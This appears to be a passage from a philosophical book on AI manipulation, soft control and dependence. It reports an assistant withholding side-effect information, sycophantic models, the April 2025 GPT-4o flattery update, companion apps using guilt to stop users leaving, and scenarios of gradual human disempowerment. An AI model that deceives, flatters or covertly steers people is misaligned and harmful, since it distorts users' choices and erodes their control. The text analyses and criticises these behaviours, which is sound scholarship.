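*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), another chapter of Sunstein's book, gives two objections to manipulation. The Kantian objection is that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist objection is that it replaces a person's choices about their own life with those of an outsider who probably knows less about it. A well-informed AI weakens the welfarist objection, just as it weakened Mill's argument from knowledge. In his earlier paper, Sunstein suggests that for a welfarist the norm against manipulation is a kind of heuristic,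 and heuristics can fail in unusual cases. An assistant that knew Ruth's interests better than she does, and served them, might be such a case.

Autonomy doesn't always count against the manipulator either. Suppose a woman has freely decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. If a friend manipulates her into staying away, he seems to be supporting her own decision. Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulation rarely undermines autonomy, since the target still makes the choice. She also argues that fully autonomous people would not want to rid their lives of manipulation. Her main example is courtship, which involves much calculated charm. A defender of autonomy can answer that distorting a person's beliefs makes her less able to achieve the ends she has chosen, even if she still makes the choice.

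Most people would forgive the friend because his aim was good, but they would still think it better if he had found an honest way to help. His manipulation was *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there was a real moral reason against it, although stronger reasons outweighed it. There is no such reason against a magician misdirecting an audience, because the audience came to be misdirected.

A benevolent AI will usually be more like the friend than the magician, but its excuse will often be weaker than the friend's. Manipulation is easiest to justify when nothing else would work and a great deal is at stake. Ruth's assistant could have told her about the cough and then argued that a lower risk of stroke was worth it. An AI that can out-argue elite debaters, as one did in the British experiments described earlier, can seldom claim that honest argument was hopeless, though it might be hopeless with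 someone who is panicking or too ill to reason with.

Renzo thinks that manipulating people for their own good still uses them. The manipulator adopts the other person's happiness as his own end, but doesn't treat her as "free to choose whether to pursue [her] own ends and how". This explains why Ruth might resent the omission even if she agrees about the drug. Renzo's argument is less persuasive if she set the end herself. Suppose she had told the assistant to get her walking every day, by flattery if necessary, and to stop whenever she said so. The flattery would then be part of her own plan, and the moral reason against it seems to disappear, or nearly so.

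Ruth's thanks afterwards do much less to justify what the assistant did. Steering can produce its own approval, as Elena's changed weights showed, but thanks can mislead even when a person's values stay the same. Ruth may be glad that she took the drug and angry about how the assistant got her to take it. If she thanks it without knowing about the omission, she is thanking it for the result. A better test is whether she would still approve after learning exactly what it did. Doctors who treat unconscious patients may rely on later gratitude to show that they acted rightly, because they could not ask those patients beforehand, but the assistant could have asked Ruth.

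Defenders of benevolent steering also argue that framing is unavoidable, just as some arrangement of the options is. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and people can't reason about a choice until it has been framed in some way. So it can seem arbitrary to blame an AI for choosing the frame that will do the most good.

The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man called Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He uses this as cover to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. As with the teacher's seating plan, the fact that some bumps were inevitable doesn't excuse this one. A defender could object that Jones meant harm. Suppose instead that he pushes a dozing stranger out at what he correctly believes is her stop. That is kinder, but he could have asked her, "Isn't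 this your stop?", and he needs to explain why he didn't.

The framing argument therefore refutes the view that any non-rational influence is manipulation, because on that view the surgeon manipulates her patient whatever she says. But it doesn't show that all ways of choosing a frame are equally good. Choosing the frame that helps the patient understand the risk is better than choosing the one that gets his signature. If she can't tell which frame is clearer, she can give both figures in one extra sentence.

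### Manipulation without intent

The cases so far have described the assistant as though it acted for reasons. Many people doubt that AI systems have intentions, and several of the definitions of manipulation require them. Noggle's 1996 definition uses the word "attempt", and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, interprets Noggle's account as requiring that the manipulator influence people intentionally. Renzo's definition also requires intentional interference. On these accounts, a system without intentions can't manipulate anyone, though its owner can use it to manipulate people.

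This is awkward for the kind of system Mills and Sætra describe, such as the restaurant menu that learned to shame a man into ordering salad. If a waiter had shown him the picture to shame him, people would call it manipulation. The picture on the menu affected him in the same way, even though the owner only wanted her customers to be healthier and the software may have intended nothing.

Even among people, manipulation may require little intention. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives she feels neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Small children manipulate their parents before they can form elaborate plans.

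The other accounts make it easier to count a machine as a manipulator. Sunstein's definitions describe a kind of influence and don't mention a state of mind. The strict bypassing account doesn't require intentions either, if it concerns only the psychological mechanism. The definition from Susser and colleagues is less clear about machines. A system can "target" a weakness in the sense that it retains whatever tactics work on people who have it, but the phrase "use of information technology" suggests that the manipulator is whoever uses the system.

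Klenk's 2022 definition refers to aims, but his 2024 version replaces them with functions, so applying it doesn't require finding an intention in the machine. A subscription page that makes joining easy and leaving hard has the function of keeping customers, whatever its designers intended. A video recommender has the function of keeping people watching. Such a system manipulates if the goal of revealing reasons does not help explain why it shows people what it does.

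This explains how the warmth could be strategic even if nobody told the assistant to be warm. If training kept the warm wording because users then followed the advice more often, the warmth serves to get advice followed, even without any plan. If training kept the wording only because users enjoyed it, the warmth has a different function, though Ruth would read the same sentences. So we would have to know something about the training to tell whether the warmth was strategic.

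Klenk's view is also broad. It would count lane markings that make drivers think they are going too fast as manipulative, because the markings have a function and reveal no reasons. Klenk acknowledges that his view risks classifying too much of what generative AI does as manipulative. Other philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". Another option is to blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulative methods, whatever they intended.

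Which option is best depends partly on why manipulation is wrong. If the wrong lies in showing disrespect, a system with no attitudes can hardly commit it, and the complaint must be against the people who built the system. But manipulation may instead be wrong because it leaves someone with a distorted view of her choice, in which case it makes no difference to Ruth whether the distortion was intended. This second reason seems more important for deciding whether to change a system. An owner can't, for example, defend the restaurant's picture on the grounds that the software had no harmful intent.

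### Manipulation and control

An assistant can manipulate someone without controlling them. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that a yoga class has only two places left when it has ten, and she books one. It has manipulated her on almost any account, since it gave her a false belief to hurry her. But it has determined only how she spends one Tuesday evening. If she dislikes the class, she won't go back, and the rest of her life goes on as before.

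Suppose a different assistant never does anything of the kind. It gives Ruth all the relevant facts, explains its reasoning, says what it is unsure of and recommends what it thinks is best supported. It is right so often that she follows its advice on her diet, savings, holidays and quarrels with her sister, and after ten years she can hardly remember deciding any other way. It has never tricked her, and it chose its explanations because they showed her the reasons. It meets Klenk's standard of honest influence, the most demanding in the table. Yet it determines far more of what she does than the assistant that lied about the yoga class.

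That may be harmless, since she may simply have an excellent adviser. Whether it amounts to soft AI control depends on things the accounts of manipulation don't cover, such as how hard it would be for her to go against the advice and whether anyone could stop the assistant if its advice changed.

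## When guidance becomes control

Ruth's honest AI assistant has advised her well for ten years, and she follows nearly everything it recommends. Whether it also controls her depends on three things: whether she could easily go against its advice (*resistibility*), whose view prevails when they want different things (*disagreement*), and whether she could stop the assistant or its owner from using their position against her (*domination*). A system can pass one test and fail another, and the domination test is the hardest for a well-meaning AI to pass.

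### Whether people can easily resist

An employee may be able to leave a pension plan with one telephone call but never be in a position to think of doing so. In *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, Saghai (2013) therefore argues that a nudge must leave every option in place and also be *substantially noncontrolling*, meaning that the person could easily avoid doing what the nudge favours if she did not want to do it.

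For Saghai, someone can easily resist an influence if she can notice the pressure and stop herself from giving in to it. The influence must not weaken those abilities, or act on her when hurry, tiredness, stress or deference to authority has already weakened them. He calls an influence that leaves people's options open but is not easy to resist a *behavioural prod*. In his main example, an investigator leads people to believe that they loved asparagus the first time they tried it as children. They then like it more and will pay more for it. They can still buy another vegetable, but they can hardly resist the influence of a memory that they don't know is false.

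By this standard, a message that is a nudge in the morning can be a prod late at night. A hypernudge that learns when people give in may well end up targeting the hours when they are tired, even if nobody intended it. Deference is a harder problem because it results from a good record. If Ruth's assistant has been right for ten years, going against it takes more effort than it did in the first week. That affects how free she is to ignore its advice, though it seems odd to hold this against the advice.

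Saghai applies his condition to the average member of the group that a policy affects. *Shifting the concept of nudge*, a reply to his article, uses a different test, which is whether the influence is easily resistible from the perspective of the person it affects. This version suits AI better. An average makes sense for a cafeteria counter that everyone walks past, but a personalised system could send each message only to the people who can't resist it, and a trial on average users would not reveal the problem.

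Saghai himself points out a larger gap in the condition. Some influences give a person a preference where she had none. She then has no contrary wish, so asking whether she could easily have acted on it makes little sense. In a reply to his critics, Saghai (2013) reworded the condition to require only that she can easily resist the attempt to influence her. The new wording can cover someone with no prior view, but she would still have no reason to resist. Mary, who liked whichever health plan the default gave her, is in this position, and so are many people who ask an assistant for advice.

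The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that nudges can reduce people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation, even when people are free to ignore them. *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, distinguishes this control from the alternatives open to a person. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan adds an alternative, while one who makes saving the default pushes people towards an option without changing the alternatives, so what they do partly reflects the employer's tactics.

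Hausman and Welch ask readers to suppose that subliminal messages worked and that a government used them to get people to brush their teeth. People who brushed because of a message they never noticed would not have chosen to do so in the same sense as a driver who wears a seat belt only to avoid a fine. Gingerich (2015) quotes their view that attempts to undermine people's control over their deliberation are "prima facie as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion".

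Subliminal messages are an extreme case, and Hausman and Welch are more lenient about ordinary nudges. If inertia or the order of the dishes would have affected a choice anyway, a nudge arguably makes the choice no less the person's own. But they maintain that deliberate shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another", even where chance would have distorted the choice just as much. This helps with the puzzle of the cafeteria counter that chance arranged exactly as the director would have. Customers reason the same way in both cases, but they carry out somebody's plan only when the director arranged the counter. To find out how much someone else's plan determines, we need to look at decisions where the two wills conflict.

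### Whose will prevails

Suppose that Ruth makes 100 decisions in a year with her assistant's help. On 80 of them, the assistant steers her towards the option she would have chosen unaided. On the other 20, it steers her towards a different option, and she takes it 15 times. The assistant has then changed three-quarters of those 20 decisions. Looking back, Ruth might still reasonably say that it changes little, because 85 of her 100 decisions (the 80 and the remaining 5) match what she would have chosen unaided.

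In general, if they agree on a share *a* of decisions and the assistant wins a share *w* of the disagreements, the share of outcomes that match Ruth's own choice is

1 − (1 − *a*)*w*

When a user and her AI assistant nearly always agree, nearly all outcomes match her choice, whoever wins their disagreements. If they agreed on 99 decisions out of 100, 99 outcomes would match her choice even if the assistant won every disagreement. A child who nearly always wants what her parents want will seldom notice that they decide. Similarly, an AI whose values are close to its users' values could have the last word on everything, and its users would rarely find out.

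The same 85 matches can therefore come from very different relationships.

| Decisions they agree on | Disagreements | Disagreements the AI wins | AI's share of wins | Outcomes matching the user's choice | Matches if they disagreed about everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 85 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 15 | 75% | 85 | 25 |
| 70 | 30 | 15 | 50% | 85 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 15 | 25% | 85 | 75 |

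Each of these four assistants changes 15 decisions, so they have the same effect as long as their aims stay the same. The last column shows what would happen if a new version of each assistant disagreed with its user about everything but kept winning disagreements at the same rate. People would probably start to resist if their assistant changed that much overnight, so the column exaggerates the likely damage from a sudden change. It is more realistic for a slow one.

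Winning a disagreement isn't always control, though. Patients often give way to their doctors because the doctors know more. Suppose Ruth and the assistant disagree 20 times, and the assistant is right 12 times and wrong 8 times, by standards she would accept on reflection. If it wins all 12 disagreements where it is right and 3 of the 8 where it is wrong, Ruth mostly gives way when she should. If it wins 9 of the 12 and 6 of the 8, it still wins 15 in total, but it wins 75% of the time whether it is right or wrong. The second pattern looks much more like control, because whether Ruth takes the advice doesn't depend on how good it is.

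A simple count also treats all decisions as equal. The 15 that the assistant won might all be about lunch, while Ruth's 5 might include whether to move house. Saghai thinks that others should have as little control as possible over choices that matter greatly to a self-determined life, such as certain decisions about reproduction and the end of life. Even an easily resisted nudge may be too much for these choices. He sees no need for a presumption against influence over many everyday health choices. An assistant that won half the arguments about having children would therefore be more worrying than one that won every argument about a trivial purchase.

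Frequent agreement could also mean that Ruth is in charge. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt, 2017) describes an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who compares this kind of control to riding a horse. A rider whose horse is already going the right way can leave the reins alone and still be in control, because she would pull on them if it turned. To tell her apart from a rider who goes wherever the horse takes her, we would need to know what happens when the horse turns.

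The disagreement test is least useful when the assistant has caused the agreement. After a year of stories about burnout, Elena and her assistant both favour the quieter life, so there is no disagreement to detect. Her "unaided choice" would have to mean what she would have wanted if she had never used the assistant, and after ten years nobody can observe that. Researchers could compare people randomly given an assistant with people who were not, but this would show only the average shift, not what Elena would have wanted.

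### The kindly master

In republican political theory, *domination* is being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is used, so Pettit's theory doesn't depend on finding disagreements. His best-known example is a slave whose kind master lets him go where he likes and never beats him. On the usual view of liberty as the absence of interference, this slave seems free, at least while the kindness lasts. Pettit holds that he is unfree, because the master can withdraw his kindness and the slave does as he pleases only with the master's permission.

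Someone can also interfere with another person's choices without dominating them. In another of Pettit's examples, which Schmidt retells, a woman who wants to eat less sugar gives her partner the key to the sweet cupboard, on the understanding that she can have it back at 24 hours' notice. The partner interferes with her choices by refusing her the key, but on terms that she set and can change.

Ruth's assistant is closer to the master than to the partner if its owner can alter it at will. This would be true even if the assistant had won none of its disagreements with Ruth, since the next version might win them all. The owner may be the one with power over her even when the assistant means well. If nobody could alter the assistant any more, the AI itself might be her master instead. The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes this point in the title of his article *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our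 Master*.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that only actual or probable interference reduces freedom. They measure a person's freedom by the combinations of actions open to her. A slave who avoids beatings by flattering his master can go to the market, but he can't both go to the market and stop flattering the master, so he has lost freedom even if the master never touches him. This explains most of what seems wrong with the slave's position without appealing to power the master doesn't use. Where interference really is very unlikely, they see no significant loss of freedom. Kramer imagines a giant, far stronger and cleverer than the people of his community, who could easily rule them but hates the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. His neighbours hardly seem less free because he exists.

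The giant is a good model for an AI that means well, and the objection has some force. Ruth doesn't need to flatter her assistant, so she loses fewer combinations of actions than the slave does. But the giant's neighbours are safe only if his character is settled, and the example assumes that it is. Ten years of good advice are weaker evidence about a version of the assistant that the company hasn't trained yet than about the versions that gave the advice. The giant also lives in the hills, whereas the assistant takes part in most of Ruth's decisions. Carter and Kramer could therefore agree that she is less free than she seems, because nobody knows how likely interference is. They would disagree with Pettit only about an AI that people had excellent reason to trust permanently.

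Niko Kolodny doubts that anyone could escape domination as Pettit describes it. A person's neighbours could band together and lock her in her house, and she can't control whether they do. A state strong enough to stop them could also lock her up. If unchecked power to interfere is enough to make people unfree, then everyone is always unfree. Pettit answers that a people can share control of its state, but Kolodny thinks this doesn't solve the problem of what citizens could do if they banded together.

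In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny suggests that the real complaint in such cases is about inferiority, or standing below another person in a social hierarchy. This explains the slave's complaint well, but it has strange consequences for AI. If the wrong lies in being another *person's* inferior, a machine that ran Ruth's life would wrong her only by placing her below its owners. If the AI had no owner, she would have no complaint of this kind, although she might have less say in her own life than ever. Inferiority is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

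Kolodny's objection does show that domination has to be a matter of degree. Ruth's neighbours would have to organise, would risk prison and would probably fail. A company that wanted to change what her assistant recommends might need only to publish an update. The important differences are how easily someone could use the power, what it would cost them, and whether she could leave first. (Leaving becomes harder if she has lost the skill of deciding for herself, which a later section discusses.)

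### Whether steering is interference

Another objection to the domination argument is that Pettit defines domination as a power to *interfere*, and steering may not be interference. He counts deception and manipulation as interference but not honest advice, and Schmidt reports that Pettit approves of nudges that are not unduly manipulative or deceptive. An assistant that only sets disclosed defaults and gives fair reasons may never interfere with anyone in Pettit's sense.

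Schmidt avoids the problem by using a broader definition, in which one agent has *alien control* over another when it has the power to influence her life and she does not control that power. This plainly includes steering. It also seems to include a popular novelist whose books change her readers, since they have no say in what she writes, though few people would say that she controls them.

Pettit's own theory contains a better answer, because domination depends on what an agent could do. Suppose Ruth's assistant chooses her news, summarises her doctor's letters and drafts her replies. It has done this honestly for ten years, but the same position would allow it to leave out a letter or misreport a diagnosis. The assistant gained that power by steering her, whether or not steering is itself interference.

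A friend could lie to Ruth too, but if he falsely told her that a drug was safe, her pharmacist might correct him. She has less protection from an assistant that also reads her the leaflet and writes her messages to the pharmacist. Honest guidance therefore comes closer to control as the same system handles more of what a person could use to check it. The guidance need not get worse for this to happen, which is why the accounts of manipulation did not cover it.

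Schmidt thinks that governments can nudge people without exercising alien control if a watchful citizen could detect the nudges with reasonable effort, and if voters, courts and public interest groups keep control of the policy. He points out that people already live with car safety rules and drug approvals that are harder to understand than a pension default. His defence of public nudges is convincing, but it gives much less support to nudges by a privately owned assistant, since he also argues that companies' nudges usually lack transparency and democratic control. Even a watchful user would struggle to recognise a nudge in a message that appears only on her own phone.

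### What people lose

Ruth may still seem to have lost nothing, because she is healthier and richer than she would have been alone. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) helps explain this by distinguishing *power-over* from *power-to*. *Power-over* is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, including building a good life.

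An assistant can increase people's power-to and someone's power over them at the same time. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients, because one person's capacity to do things needn't reduce anyone else's. Domination, however, always requires someone to be dominated. Ruth can therefore have more power-to than ever while her assistant, or its owner, gains power over her. If people judge their situation by what they are able to do, they will notice their new abilities but not the power someone has gained over them.

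Power-over isn't always objectionable. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the players train and which positions they play. The coach has the team's consent and uses the power to develop the players' skills and careers, so the coach doesn't disempower them. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power-over, and he mostly leaves open what makes power-over illegitimate.

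Bales's argument is about AI systems that seek power and don't care whether humans flourish, so it doesn't carry over directly to a benevolent one. He takes from Allen the view that power over people is domination unless it is "exercised for their benefit". On this view, a truly benevolent assistant wouldn't dominate its users, but a commercial one that helped them only because this was profitable would, since he thinks that power can dominate people even when it happens to benefit them. The harm of that domination then has to be weighed against the benefits. On Pettit's view, both assistants could dominate their users, because good motives don't give users any control.

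The coach's players also keep what they gain if the coach leaves, whereas much of Ruth's extra power-to might last only as long as the assistant keeps helping her. If the assistant's owner could withdraw it tomorrow, the help that increases her capacity also gives the owner power over her. Similarly, a tenant who can use his landlord's car can travel further but has a new reason to stay on good terms with the landlord.

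Bales describes two further kinds of disempowerment. *Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a desirable life, for example through lack of food, shelter or social connections. A well-meaning assistant would mostly strengthen that capacity. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales notes that AI systems could also affect those decisions indirectly, by shaping what people believe and want. He doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, presumably because people would still be making the decisions, but he thinks it raises similar issues.

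### Steering a society

Indirect influence of this kind can have a very small effect on each person and still decide what happens to everyone. Suppose a city holds a referendum on a new tram line and, without AI, 505,000 people would vote against it and 495,000 in favour. But 600,000 of these voters use the same assistant, which has concluded that the tram would be good for their health and puts the favourable news first. If this moves 1.4% of its users, or 8,400 people, from no to yes, the tram wins by 503,400 votes to 496,600. (DellaVigna and Linos found this average effect for American nudge units; it is used here only to give a sense of scale.)

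The assistant has decided the result, even though more than 99% of voters voted as they would have anyway. If researchers examined any one voter, they would almost certainly find no sign of control.

Human advisers also influence votes, but their influence tends to cancel out. Suppose the same 600,000 people are divided equally among 1,000 advisers, each of whom moves 1.4% of their 600 clients towards the side the adviser prefers. If the advisers choose sides independently and are equally likely to favour either, the typical net shift is 8.4 × √1,000, or about 270 votes, far short of the more than 5,000 needed to change the result. A single assistant has about thirty times the effect because all its small pushes go the same way. Several assistants would act like one if training on similar material had given them similar leanings.

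Real advisers are not fully independent, and a newspaper with 600,000 readers could have the same effect as the assistant. But everyone can read the newspaper's front page and its rivals can reply to it, while the assistant's case for the tram may be different in each of 600,000 conversations.

Small effects on many people can add up outside politics too. If an assistant makes nursing sound slightly less attractive to millions of school-leavers, hospitals may run short of nurses, even though hardly anyone's career has changed. No user has reason to complain, and the assistant may have given each of them sensible advice. The disagreement test therefore has to cover collective outcomes as well, which means asking what a population would have decided without the system. This is harder to answer for a population than for an individual because people influence one another.

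Steering can also make mistakes harder to correct. In *Nudge and Democracy* (2011), which introduces an article he wrote with Cosma Shalizi, Farrell objects that nudging provides little feedback, not that it is coercive. People who dislike a law know that it exists and can campaign against it. If an AI assistant steered voters toward a tram that turned out to be a mistake, they would blame themselves or the council. The assistant's part would probably never come up, and it could give the same kind of advice about the next project.

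Alexis de Tocqueville feared something similar from democratic government. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined an immense and protective power standing above a crowd of equal citizens, each absorbed in private life. It would provide for their needs, manage their main concerns and keep them content, but would seldom force anyone to act. People's wills would be "softened, bent, and guided", until a nation resembled a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as its shepherd. He compared this power to a parent who never wants the children to grow up.

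Tocqueville also thought that elections would not be enough to prevent this kind of control. Citizens would leave their dependence briefly to choose a master and then return to it, consoling themselves that they had picked their own guardians. Similarly, people who are free to switch between AI assistants could choose which one guides them and still be guided in almost everything.

Tocqueville was describing a danger, and his description isn't evidence that gentle guidance makes people timid. Many countries later built large welfare states, and their citizens did not obviously become timid. But those governments worked mostly through general rules and payments, and they could not advise each citizen on what to say to a sister or which job to take. An AI could give such advice, so it could be much closer to the power he imagined. Unlike the government he described, it could also guide people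 without the "network of small, complicated rules" that he expected to wear them down.

### Losing influence when nobody steers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society even without a shepherd like the one Tocqueville described. In its account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people control them explicitly, in ways such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people. Firms need workers, whose wages let them buy what the firms make. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and the soldiers might refuse an order.

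The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Social systems serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought.
2. AI could replace much of that work, and competition would push firms and states to use it.
3. The systems would then have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to make them.
4. Losses in one system would spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
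5. People could therefore lose most of their influence even if no AI tried to take it.

To support the third step, Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such states can become less responsive to the public. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, the same might happen in democracies. They would still hold elections, but votes would matter less. Redistribution would help people to live, but it could also make them dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

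The comparison with oil is suggestive, but it doesn't show the outcome is inevitable. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, though it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. The second step is also uncertain, because the argument holds only if AI replaces people in most kinds of work.

Gradual disempowerment, unlike soft AI control, doesn't require anyone to get their way. In the tram referendum, the assistant had a view and the result followed it. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each AI may do what its user or owner asked and still help produce an outcome that no person or AI wanted. The disagreement test then has no second party whose wishes can be compared with people's, and there may be no master who could stop being kind.

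The two problems therefore call for different evidence. Evidence of soft control would be a system whose preferences predict what people do. For gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A city could ban its residents' assistants from having any view on trams and still come to get most of its revenue from data centres, leaving the council little reason to hold a referendum.

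The problems can also make each other worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to rely increasingly on AI for news, advice and companionship, which would give AI systems more opportunity to steer them. And if people's work mattered less, they would have less bargaining power to oppose that steering.

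## How reliance on an AI is cultivated

People may come to rely on an AI, as Ruth did, because it is good at helping them. But a company can also make money by being needed, and the usual way of training an assistant can encourage people to lean on it even if nobody at the company intends this.

### Use, reliance and dependence

Someone *uses* an assistant when it is one of several sources and she could easily manage without it, as when she asks for a soup recipe. She *relies* on it when she acts on its answers without checking them, and her reliance is *justified* if she has good reason to think the answers are right. She is *dependent* on it if, without it, she would struggle to do things that matter to her. *Managed dependence* is reliance that the system or its maker fosters and that gives it a lasting hold over her choices.

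Dependence can be reasonable. A man with diabetes needs his doctor to prescribe insulin, and he usually takes her advice without checking it. The disease created his need, and she would be pleased if he needed her less. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, argue that even this kind of relationship could disempower a patient, because the doctor controls the prescriptions and shapes his understanding of his own health. They add that medicine addresses this danger through ethical training and a duty to respect patients' autonomy and act in their interest.

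A driver who can no longer find his way without a satnav has lost a skill, but the satnav takes him where he has already decided to go. It might send him past one petrol station instead of another, but it has little say in how he lives. (Losing the skill of choosing would be more serious, and the next section deals with that.)

A companion chatbot, an app that offers friendship or romance through conversation, can deepen the need it meets. A lonely man may have good reason to talk to one on a bad evening. But if he starts staying in to talk to it, he may see less of his friends and become lonelier. The app's maker would profit from this because it earns more the longer he stays, whereas a doctor who made her patients ill so that they would come back would lose her licence.

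To distinguish managed dependence from ordinary dependence, it helps to ask whether a product increases the need it meets, and whether its maker gains from that increase. The answers don't depend on anyone's intent. Training can foster dependence without anyone planning it, much as the restaurant's menu made a customer feel ashamed although nobody had chosen the picture.

### Training on approval

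Developers usually train a language model to predict text first, then adjust it using feedback. People rate or compare answers, the developer builds a *preference model* that predicts which answers people will like, and further training makes high-scoring answers more common. Developers now combine this with other methods, such as training on written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma and colleagues. Most of this feedback records what people liked when they gave it.

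Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her sister and asks her assistant what to do. The assistant could agree that her sister behaved badly and write a message for Ruth to send. Or it could ask what her sister might have meant and suggest that Ruth sleep on it. The first answer is more pleasant to read and leaves her little to do, so many people would probably rate it higher. Training on those ratings produces more answers like it. Ruth then brings her next quarrel to the assistant too, because it takes her side and writes her messages, and she can become dependent on it without anyone intending that.

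Experiments support parts of this account. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer of every selected post was in the wrong, but the models' answers contradicted this verdict 51% of the time on average. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because even a model that made random mistakes on these posts could only err in the writer's favour. But the models also endorsed users' actions more often than human advisers did in response to general requests for advice.

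In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own past with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version. After eight rounds of conversation, people with the sycophantic version felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also trusted the AI more, rated its answers about 9% higher, and were about half a point more willing to use it again. The later version in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people and again finds that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI can make people less willing to take responsibility.

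This is good evidence that an AI's agreement makes people approve of it and expect to come back. It is weaker evidence of dependence, despite the title, because the experiments measured people's intentions after one conversation, not their behavior over the following months.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of approval changing a model in a way its developer didn't want. The update was released over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

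OpenAI had made several changes at once, including to how the model used memory and recent data. It had also added a *reward signal*, a score the model is trained to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' approval gives them 5 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins 7.4 to 6.6, but at 50% the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 6.5. The result flips once approval counts for more than a third. A developer who only wanted to listen to users more could cross that threshold without ever deciding that flattery is good.

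OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their impressions were OpenAI's only grounds for holding the update back. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

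The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it repeated the mistake in the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to please people, and the trial checked whether it did. The testers' impressions were more useful because they didn't depend on that measure.

OpenAI's account shows that a developer can unintentionally push a model towards telling people what they want to hear, and that the developer's usual measures of success may improve as a result. The account is the company's own early assessment, and because OpenAI made several changes at once, it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It also can't show whether flattery makes people dependent, because the update lasted only a few days.

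OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help when people come to regret the advice they took. It would help much less with dependence, because someone who can't do without an assistant may be satisfied with it for years. Elena, whose assistant changed what she valued, would also have given it excellent long-term ratings.

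Sycophancy may make a user easier to control later, even though a sycophantic assistant always gives way to her. If she comes to trust the assistant more than her friends, and tells it about every quarrel, a later version that disagreed with her would start with all of that trust.

### Apps that discourage goodbyes

Companion apps have a more direct reason to foster reliance, because many earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when someone tries to leave. Users who say goodbye before closing the app give it a last chance to keep them. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a goodbye, and the share rose above half among some of the longest.

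De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before saying it was leaving. Two of the researchers then classified a reply as manipulative if it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something worth staying for, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye or described holding the user back. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, had none.

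De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by paying 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Some people got a friendly farewell and sent an average of 0.23 further messages. Others read that the companion wanted to say one more thing before they left. They sent 3.60 messages and stayed for about 98 seconds, compared with 16 for the first group. Other tactics had smaller effects. A reply in which the companion grabbed the person's arm led to 1.59 further messages, and one that said "I exist solely for you" led to 0.93.

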